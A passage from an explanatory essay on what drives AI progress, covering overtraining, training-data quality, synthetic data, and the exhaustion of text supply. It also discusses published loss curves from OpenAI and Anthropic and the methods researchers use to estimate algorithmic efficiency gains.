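Developers now depart from this rule on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that 20 is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that will run its model billions of times also cares about the cost of each answer, and smaller models are cheaper to run. So it trains a small model on far more text than the rule recommends, which researchers call overtraining. Reinforcement learning adds to the incentive, because that stage of training also runs the model many times.

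| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 210 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 16 trillion | 40 |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 235 billion | 36 trillion | 150 |

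Meta spent 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the largest of its Llama 3.1 models. If it had followed the rule with the same amount of computation, it would have trained a model of about 560 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3 is further from the rule than it appears in the table, because each token passes through only 22 billion of its parameters. The ratio of training tokens to those parameters is about 1,600.

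If compute grows fivefold a year and developers follow the rule, training text should grow by a factor of the square root of five, or about 2.2, each year. Epoch AI estimates that language datasets actually grow by a factor of 3.7 a year. The two rates cover different sets of models, so the comparison is rough.

### Changing the text and nothing else

Two models trained on the same number of tokens can still differ a lot if one trained on better text. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) measured this by keeping the network and training procedure fixed and varying only the text. They drew the text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens they had extracted from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

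Their 416 experiments showed that filtering matters a great deal. The best filter was a simple program trained on samples of good and bad text to recognise the pairs of neighbouring words typical of each. (The same kind of program can remove dangerous pages.) Changing the filter's details raised a 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 35% to 44%. With the best filtered collection and more training, a model of that size reached 64%, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which had used 6.6 times as much compute. Human judgments of page quality were of limited use.

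In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who had interviewed Amodei, and Jerry Han compared the effects of better text and better training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they took one published recipe and one public text collection, which made 49 pairings. A recipe covers things like the design of the network and the procedure for adjusting its parameters. For 2019 they used GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. For 2025 they used the recipe of OLMo-2, an open model, and UltraFineWeb, which draws on crawls of the whole web and filters them much more cleverly.

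The researchers searched for the best split between parameters and tokens at each of five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They couldn't compare the models by loss, because each had learned from different text, so they scored them on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Then they compared how much compute the older and newer versions needed to reach a given score.

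At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better training text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 (1.51 a year), and six years of better training recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7 (1.24 a year).

Patel and Han concluded that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, because giving each recipe and each collection a fixed bonus explained 88% of the variation in scores across the grid. Measured in compute, though, the gains overlap considerably. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 would give a 44-fold gain, but when they compared the 2025 pairing directly with the 2019 one, the gain was about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57 times a year.

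They also give good reasons to doubt that data would outweigh other factors by so much in a large model. Their biggest runs used about a fifty-millionth of Grok 4's compute. Much of the work on recipes since 2019 went into making huge runs possible, because as models and clusters of chips get larger, the adjustments to the parameters can grow out of control or shrink to nothing, and memory runs out. A technique that prevents these problems helps little in a tiny run, where they don't arise.

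The advantage of clean text may also shrink with scale. A small model has little capacity, and junk text uses up some of it, while a large model can train on plenty of mediocre text and still learn what is useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large training run would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than using a bigger collection of lower average quality.

Other choices in the experiment could have biased the result in either direction. The experimenters could not tune every recipe fully, so the gain from recipes is more uncertain than their error bars show, and they didn't count techniques that make a finished model cheaper to run. Their tests favour ordinary English web prose. Models trained on the Pile, which mixes in medical papers, computer code and patents, did much worse on these tests than models trained on the 2019 text, but a coding test might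 have ranked the two datasets differently. On the other hand, the experimenters left out text written by experts or other models, which now takes up much of companies' effort on data. The experiment also covers only pretraining, and Patel and Han think many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning.

DataComp-LM found that datasets that did well with 400-million-parameter models mostly also did well with 7-billion-parameter models, with a correlation of 0.885. The ranking of datasets therefore mostly holds at the larger size, but the gain from better data may not stay as large, and even 7 billion parameters is small.

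### Why better data counts as better algorithms

Most estimates of AI progress divide it into only two parts, compute and algorithmic progress. Better training text lowers the compute needed for a given score, so these estimates count it as algorithmic progress. Llama 3 8B needed 6.6 times as much compute as the DataComp-LM model to reach about the same score. Under the standard method, that difference would count as a 6.6-fold algorithmic gain, even though the DataComp-LM model was an ordinary transformer.

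Idahl's 2026 position paper, *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, argues that open projects should spend at least 80% of their development compute on improving data, because large gains from doing so are common. It cites reported gains of 6 to 9 times from filtering, selecting and generating text.

Evidence from finished models points the same way, but more weakly. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) predicted the benchmark scores of 92 open models. Their predictions were 3% to 28% better when they included the mix of training text and the design of the network than when they used only size and token count. Training data with 15% to 25% computer code seemed to give the best balance between language and coding performance. These are correlations across models from many different teams, so they can't establish causes. The modest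 improvement also shows how much scale predicts by itself.

There is a case for counting better data selection as algorithmic progress, since a filter is a program and knowing which text to keep is know-how that spreads much as a new network design does. But the collections that Patel and Han compared are mostly selections from the same Common Crawl archive, and a developer can improve a fixed archive only so far by discarding its worst text. If much of the measured algorithmic progress came from better selection, that part of it has a limit. Their estimate of 1.57 times a year for text and recipes together is well below an earlier estimate of about three times a year for pretraining, partly because their experiment was too small to show some gains.

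### What counts as data now

Besides collecting photographs and web pages, developers now pay for material that doesn't exist until someone makes it.

Some training data comes from professionals, who write model answers and grade the ones that models produce. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil-rights lawyers in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, a San Francisco company that organises such work, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% of that came from developers of foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models, and roughly two-thirds went to the experts, according to a leaked financial document described in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). In November investors valued the company at $20 billion, according to PYMNTS's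 *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

These sums are small compared with spending on chips. Mercor's revenue from all its customers over six months was about 6% of what Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. The total is larger because Mercor has competitors, such as Scale AI and Surge AI, but it would have to be many times Mercor's revenue to rival spending on compute. Cost is a poor measure of importance, though, because a few thousand well-chosen legal examples might teach a model something that another trillion web pages would not.

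Practice tasks for reinforcement learning are another kind of data. A developer builds a simulated piece of software, gives the model a task to do in it, and writes a check for whether the task was completed. Some researchers expect these environments to replace part of the human grading. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs them.

Models can also write training text, called synthetic data. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on a mixture of real and synthetic text, and Anthropic used some synthetic data in making Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk advierte sobre el límite de datos disponibles* (2026). The start-up Writer reportedly built a model almost entirely from synthetic sources for $700,000, compared with an estimated $4.6 million for a model of similar size trained on real data. In a 2024 interview replayed in WBUR's *What happens when you train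 your AI on AI-generated data?* (2025), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that much of what we call training may turn into inference, with models generating text to feed into the next model. If Zuckerberg is right, a company with enough chips can produce part of its own data, which makes the compute view and the data view hard to separate.

### Whether the text is running out

The obvious objection to crediting data is that the supply is finite. In 2023 Amodei estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall progress. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) is the best-known attempt to estimate when the text will run out.

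Villalobos and colleagues started from Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion web pages. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per average page and 4 bytes per token, that makes some 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they settled on 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then adjusted for quality and repetition. Developers can use only 10% to 40% of web text without hurting performance, but training on the good part several times can be worth up to about five times as much text. After both adjustments, the effective stock came to around 300 trillion tokens.

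Training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, and Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024. At that rate, training sets would pass 300 trillion tokens in about three and a half years, which agrees with the central forecast of 2028. The full range runs from 2026 to 2032, and heavy overtraining would bring the date forward by about a year.

Some people in the industry thought the data had already run out. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators and by then a former chief scientist of OpenAI, spoke of "peak data" at a research conference. In January 2025 Elon Musk said that AI training had used up essentially all human knowledge (TRT World, *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*). This isn't literally true, since the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 are about 5% of the effective stock. It is more plausible for text that is easy to get. Common Crawl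 holds about 130 trillion tokens, and if 10% to 40% of that is usable, it provides between 13 and 52 trillion usable tokens. The training sets of Llama 3 and Qwen3 were already within that range.

Growth since the forecast has been at least as fast as predicted. Qwen3 used 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, 2.4 times what Llama 3 had used a year before, matching the predicted rate. At Epoch AI's newer estimate of 3.7 times a year, training sets would have reached 300 trillion tokens during 2026. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from August 2025, but that figure may be unreliable because it is so far above the others. OpenAI and Google don't report dataset sizes for some of their largest models, so outsiders can't tell how close the limit is.

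Meanwhile, some existing text has become harder to use because access to information on the web increasingly comes with conditions, as Lorica (2026) describes in *Something changed in how AI gets fed*. The shortage is also much worse in some languages than in others. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of the web's content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028.

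Private text is the largest unused source of training data. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* acknowledges that the easily available public text has been used up and expects models to draw more on private sources. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens. But demand is growing so quickly that adding all of this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Training on people's private messages would also be a serious breach of privacy. Paying people to write more wouldn't close the gap either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Mercor's experts add a negligible amount of text, but they are useful because they write about things that models get wrong.

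That leaves synthetic text, which is plentiful. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by 2024. But when each generation of models trains on the output of the last, the text may become more uniform and less like human writing, a problem known as model collapse. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. Synthetic data works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, coding and games. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems purely from synthetic examples. Ordinary prose has no such check, and Villalobos and colleagues were less sure that synthetic data would work there, although they still thought it one of the most promising ways round the shortage.

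Patel and Han didn't test synthetic text, but they would like someone to test whether a model learns more from synthetic expansions of a small, high-quality collection or from training on the original several times. If synthetic text adds little, they expect the main source of improvement in pretraining to stall.

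## The view that better algorithms are the main driver

Developers today need far less compute than they did ten years ago to build a model of the same ability. People who see algorithms as the main driver think this saving has mattered more than the growth in computing power or training data. Since late 2024 they have also pointed to OpenAI's models, which became much better at mathematics and programming while the pretrained networks underneath them hardly improved.

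### Matching AlexNet with less compute

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, the OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated how much compute later image-recognition networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy when trained from scratch. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

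Part of the saving came from networks that needed fewer passes through the training images, and part from networks that used fewer operations on each pass. Faster chips can't explain the saving, because Hernandez and Brown counted operations, not how long they took. Extra training images can't explain it either. For comparison, chips that doubled in speed every two years would have improved about 11-fold over the same seven years.

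The exact figure depends on how long the Toronto team trained AlexNet in 2012. If the team had stopped after 62 passes through the images instead of about 90, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold reduction in the computing power needed.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment measured savings only at AlexNet's level of accuracy, which was obsolete by 2019. A design that needs 44 times less compute to match AlexNet may save more or less at higher accuracy. Training compute also grew much faster than this saving. At Epoch AI's rate of 4.4 times a year, it grew about 30,000-fold for notable models in all fields over the same seven years. On this evidence alone, compute would look like much the larger factor.

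A similar but rougher comparison exists for language models. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's AI chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, can now beat its score on a set of 22 tests by training a model for three hours on eight Nvidia H100s, for about $73, according to a note quoted by Willison (2026). The cost fell about 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year, partly because hardware became cheaper. If a dollar had bought 1.49 times as much computing each year throughout (Epoch AI measured this rate only from 2023), hardware would account for a factor of about 16, and better methods and training text for the remaining factor of 37. This is close to the AlexNet result, but the correction is so rough that the agreement may be luck.

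### Getting more out of the same pretrained model

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can make a model more capable without any improvement in pretraining. Suppose a model has to multiply 47 by 86. Predicting "4,042" immediately is hard. If the model first writes that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, each step is an easy prediction, and so is the sum. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to take the kinds of steps that led to right answers.

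Neither reinforcement learning nor letting a model write out its working lowers pretraining loss. Developers measure that loss before reinforcement learning begins, and they measure it on existing text, where the model cannot write out its working before it predicts the next token.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training (everything after pretraining) can cut pretraining to $20 million and keep post-training at $2 million. The tenfold figure is rough because it rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

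Expanding the new techniques also took little extra compute at first. Before September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Tripling post-training compute therefore added only about 2% to the total, and Epoch AI judged it at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies rarely publish their pretraining losses, because competitors could use them to judge a company's progress. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's losses in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he argued that developers should agree on limits based partly on loss. The figures measure how well each pretrained model predicts OpenAI's internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and OpenAI's newest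 models are below 0.8.

The fall was uneven. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes an AI newsletter, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a much larger model, was the exception. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

Anthropic responded in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve and compared loss with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures for four OpenAI models appear in Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and in more detail in a report by IT之家:

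| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb that 5 points doubled the length of task a model could finish, 22 points would mean tasks about 20 times as long. (The rule describes Epoch's own index at its launch, so it applies only loosely here.)

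GPT-4.5, like GPT-4o, is not a reasoning model, but it had better pretraining and scored 10 points higher. The reasoning model o1, whose pretraining was no better than GPT-4o's, scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o. So better pretraining still helped, but reasoning helped more and was cheaper.

The three Claude Sonnet models with nearly equal losses follow the same pattern. Seven of the 10 points gained between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 came with Claude 3.7, Anthropic's first model that could reason at length before answering.

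Anthropic built its index from about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. According to Epoch AI, o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1 on the public index, close to their scores on Anthropic's. This is some evidence against the concern that Anthropic's private benchmarks favour certain kinds of model.

Kaplan interprets a model's loss as a lower bound on what it can do, but not an upper bound. A model that predicts text very well will have at least a certain level of ability, but one that predicts it less well may be stronger after reinforcement learning.

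### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was clearly better, yet Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely used less compute to train it than GPT-4.5. Until then, each new whole-numbered GPT had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the previous one. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

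OpenAI did not have enough chips to do a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP comfortably. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the company had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that such a run would take at least 200,000, probably more. The run would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to answer users' questions and run experiments.

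GPT-4.5 had also been a disappointment. Josh You believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, even though GPT-4.5 scores higher on Anthropic's overall index. Post-training looked like a better use of additional spending.

OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or keep post-training a smaller model until its total training compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's explanation is that the methods weren't ready. Scaling them up took a lot of testing, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and good practice tasks that OpenAI did not yet have. Anthropic was ahead in coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023, so Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did as much post-training on a smaller model as time allowed and released the result.

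In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the best models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest runs was growing fivefold a year, or about 56-fold in total. But the models with the most compute weren't always the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute and did not clearly beat its rivals.

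GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's. This is stronger evidence for the view that algorithms matter most than the AlexNet experiment, because it concerns new abilities at the frontier. But the comparison leaves out the compute used for experiments. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of OpenAI's spending, that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and about $9 billion in 2025. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

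Some of the compute behind a small model may also have been used to train a larger model that the public never sees. In late 2024 newspapers reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all disappointed with their latest large training runs, and Anthropic had stopped saying when it would release Claude 3.5 Opus. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes a different account from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reported that Opus had worked well and that Anthropic used it to write training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help grade that model's answers.

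Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, makes commercial sense because customers would rather have a large model's abilities at a small model's price. Anthropic charged $75 per million tokens of output for its older large model, Claude 3 Opus, and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If SemiAnalysis was right, some of Sonnet's gain at constant loss came from pretraining compute that went into Opus. There is no agreed way to count that compute. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the larger model's compute, but leaves the question open.

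### Claude models under 10²⁶ FLOP

On the day Kaplan published his loss curve, another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and in some cases considerably less. McCandlish said outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Kaplan went further, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

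10²⁶ FLOP is about five times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4 and a fifth of its estimate for Grok 4. A Claude model from 2026 is far more capable than GPT-4, and a fivefold increase in compute seems too small to explain the difference.

The figure covers all of a model's training, including post-training and reinforcement learning. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that McCandlish had confirmed this on the social network X. A figure for pretraining alone would have left out the stage that was growing fastest.

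The word "most" also allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training runs from public information, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He thinks Claude Opus 5.5 probably did too. He suggests that the models that used less are Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0.

These are guesses, and guessing is hard enough that he has had to revise earlier ones. He had estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on the price Anthropic charges and the likely cost of running a model of that size. After the disclosure, he lowered his estimates of both the model's size and the chips used to train it.

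If Nesov is right about the exceptions, Anthropic's strongest models are also the ones that used the most compute, as the compute view would predict. McCandlish's statement would still show that compute alone is a poor guide to a model's capability, but not that a developer can build the most capable models without a larger training run.

Anthropic's disclosure also weakens some of the evidence for the compute view. It implies that the outside estimates behind the trend lines have typically been too high for at least one leading company. Such overestimates would not undo a billion-fold rise since AlexNet, but they could make recent growth look steeper than it was. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their figures, so the estimates for other companies may be more accurate.

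### Reinforcement learning also takes compute

The obvious reply to the loss curves is that o3's extra 22 points also took compute, through reinforcement learning. Amodei's claim that reinforcement learning scales as pretraining does has some support from another company. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, describes "log-linear" improvement sustained over long periods of reinforcement learning. This means that each time training is multiplied by the same factor, performance rises by roughly the same amount.

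On this account, the new algorithm gave developers a second thing to scale up, and scaling it took little extra compute only because they were starting from almost nothing. According to one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would go from a hundredth of the compute used in pretraining to an equal amount in eight months. After that, tripling post-training compute would double total training compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI thought this pace could not last much more than a year, and it expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

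The timing of progress gives some support to this reply. The best score on Epoch's index has risen more than twice as fast since reasoning models appeared. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, breaks the rise down by company and finds that only OpenAI sped up in 2024. Anthropic's rate of progress doubled in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that each company sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning, while others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to its use of AI agents to write code.

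In both cases the faster rate of improvement persisted, as far as the sparse data show. A one-off discovery would raise scores once, and progress would then return to its old rate. A lasting change in rate looks more like a discovery followed by steadily growing use of compute. It could also come from a stream of smaller improvements to the method, and we can't tell which from scores alone.

The reply doesn't refute the algorithm view. OpenAI had plenty of chips in 2023, but it could not have built o1 just by scaling up its existing methods. Someone first had to work out how to make reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning effective.

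Post-training may also depend on how good the pretrained model is. Pachocki writes that GPT-4, with a loss of about 0.91, was good at using written-out reasoning, and that this led OpenAI to develop the ability further. If so, the algorithm that produced o1 would have been of little use until pretraining had reached a certain level.

It is unclear whether developers now need better pretraining again. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that post-training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

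### OpenAI's pretraining is improving again

Mowshowitz reads the graph of OpenAI's loss as falling again from GPT-5.3 onwards after a flat stretch, with a very large drop between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 and another for the next, unreleased model. Pachocki says OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems once the company moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He expects more new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

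The claim that post-training accounts for nearly all the gains fits 2023 to 2025 much better than 2026. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics but doubts that it shows the lower loss caused the jump, since everything about the models was improving at once. OpenAI's reinforcement learning was presumably improving too.

More compute, more or better text, and better algorithms can all lower the loss, so a falling loss alone doesn't show that compute was responsible. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, without dividing the credit between them, and a smaller part to AI systems automating some of the work. Nesov thinks that techniques new in 2026 made each unit of pretraining compute about three times as effective. This is another guess from outside the companies, but if it is right, better algorithms caused a good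 part of the drop.

### Problems with the loss figures

Companies test their models on different text and train them on different mixtures of text, so Kaplan warns that only the shapes of the OpenAI and Anthropic curves can be compared, not their heights. The choice of text also matters when comparing models from one company. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of his comparison because they had trained on so little code that their performance on OpenAI's codebase would be a poor measure of their general ability.

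Companies also differ in how they split text into tokens, and OpenAI changed its own method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a passage of code takes 100 tokens and the average loss is 0.91, for a total of 91. If a new method splits the same passage into 95 tokens and the model predicts it equally well, the total stays at 91 but the average rises to 0.96. A real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could therefore look like no change, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for this. The concern applies to the long flat stretch of the curve but not to the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3, since all three came after the switch.

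Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written on AI scaling, suspects that the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it tested on a small amount of text.

Companies can make their figures comparable by cooperating. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code, split into tokens the same way, and got a loss of 0.819, which it describes as close to that of the pretrained version of GPT-5.6 Sol. For companies that use different tokens, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests measuring loss per byte of text.

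### Algorithms that come from compute

Kaplan, who credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which require chips.

Anthropic's spending suggests that much of its computing happens outside final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million for about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at the same price would cost about $100 million. That is roughly 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The rest had to cover customers' use of Claude, other models and research. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing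 by 4x per year*).

Ideas may sometimes need much less than that. Pachocki points out that although pretraining research relies heavily on experiments, researchers have a long history of missing simple insights for years. He thinks AI systems could start finding such insights in quick succession as early as 2027, as they recently did in mathematics.

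## How researchers divide the credit, and why their estimates differ

Researchers agree that better methods keep cutting the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, but their estimates of the yearly reduction range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, cites this range. The difference compounds, so after three years a developer would need a 27th of the original compute at the low estimate and about a 200,000th at the high one.

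### Working out algorithmic progress by subtraction

Researchers can't measure algorithmic progress directly, so they calculate it by subtracting the contribution of compute from the total improvement in models. They score each model's ability, either by its loss on a fixed text or by its results on benchmarks, and estimate how much compute went into training it. Then they work out the effect of compute alone, ideally from a family of models that one company trained in the same way at several sizes.

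Suppose that within such a family, ten times the compute adds 10 points, and that a new model scores 25 points more than an old one after using ten times the compute. Researchers attribute 10 of those points to compute and call the remaining 15 algorithmic progress.

They then convert the remainder into compute. At 10 points for each tenfold increase, 15 points are worth 10^1.5, or about 32 times the compute. In effect, the new model had 10 × 32 = 320 times as much compute as the old one. The general formula is:

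effective compute = training compute × algorithmic gain

The algorithmic gain is how many times more compute the old methods would have needed to match the new ones. Total progress is this gain multiplied by the growth in compute, so the logarithms of the two factors add, and researchers can give each one's share of the total.

Economists do the same with national output. Robert Solow subtracted the growth that more workers and machines could explain, and economists call the rest the Solow residual. In both cases, any error in the other measurements ends up in the remainder.

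### Three times a year, from 2012 to 2023

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected results for over 400 language models on three standard texts, two made of Wikipedia articles and one of newspaper articles. The calculation needed each model's loss, publication date, parameter count and number of training tokens, and they had all four for 231 of the models.

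They started from the formula that DeepMind fitted to its Chinchilla experiments and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

L = A/(N·e^(nt))^α + B/(D·e^(dt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and n and d are the yearly rates at which parameters and tokens become more effective. If n is 0.5, a parameter in one year does the work of about 1.65 parameters from the year before. Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute from better methods grows at the rate n + d. (The team left out the formula's floor, E, because its data couldn't pin it down.)

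The team tried about 90 versions of this formula and judged each by how well it predicted results for models left out of the fit. Its preferred version implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 6.1 months. Pooling the versions gives a halving time of 7.5 months, which means the compute needed falls by a factor of about 3 each year.

The 90% interval runs from about 2 to 22 months, or from 64 times a year down to 1.5 times. Almost every later estimate falls inside it, although the team was sceptical of the fast end.

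The central estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms between 2014 and 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Physical compute accounted for 58% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues warn against taking the 22,000 literally, since no pair of models in their data shows a saving even half that large. They estimate that the switch to the transformer alone reduced the compute needed 9.6-fold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

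This method scores models only on predicting text, so it can't register what reinforcement learning adds. The data also end before reasoning models appeared.

### Six times a year, from benchmark scores

Anson Ho of Epoch AI was a lead author of the 2024 paper and of the 2025 one that introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index made it possible to repeat the exercise with benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues assumed in 2025 that:

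capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The number k measures how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods. The team estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, because the models within a generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Ten times the compute therefore adds 0.168 × 2.3, or about 0.39, on the earlier scale the paper used, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

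With k fixed, b can be calculated for each model from its score and compute. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To raise scores by the same amount through compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The numbers are reasonably consistent. Compute growing fivefold a year should add 0.27 (0.168 × ln 5) to capability each year, and algorithms add 0.30, for a total of 0.57. The capability of the leading models actually rose by 0.55 a year.

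The weak point is k, which is based on 12 models from one company. The first two Llama generations imply compute savings by factors of 5 and 4 a year, but Llama 3.1 implies a factor of 20. Extra compute improved capability less in that family, so more of the industry's improvement is attributed to algorithms. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the difference and trust the Llama 3.1 figure less. Combining the uncertainty from all three families gives a range of 1 to 50 times a year.

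They also tried other ways of doing the calculation:

| Method | Fall in compute needed, per year |
|---|---|
| k from all models with known compute | 2.7 times |
| k from model families, including distilled models | 5 times |
| k from the three Llama families (main estimate) | 6 times |
| The same k, following the models with the best methods instead of the highest scores | 9 times |
| Direct comparison of models with similar scores | 10 times (median; range 2 to 400) |
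| One regression on compute and release date together | 20 times |

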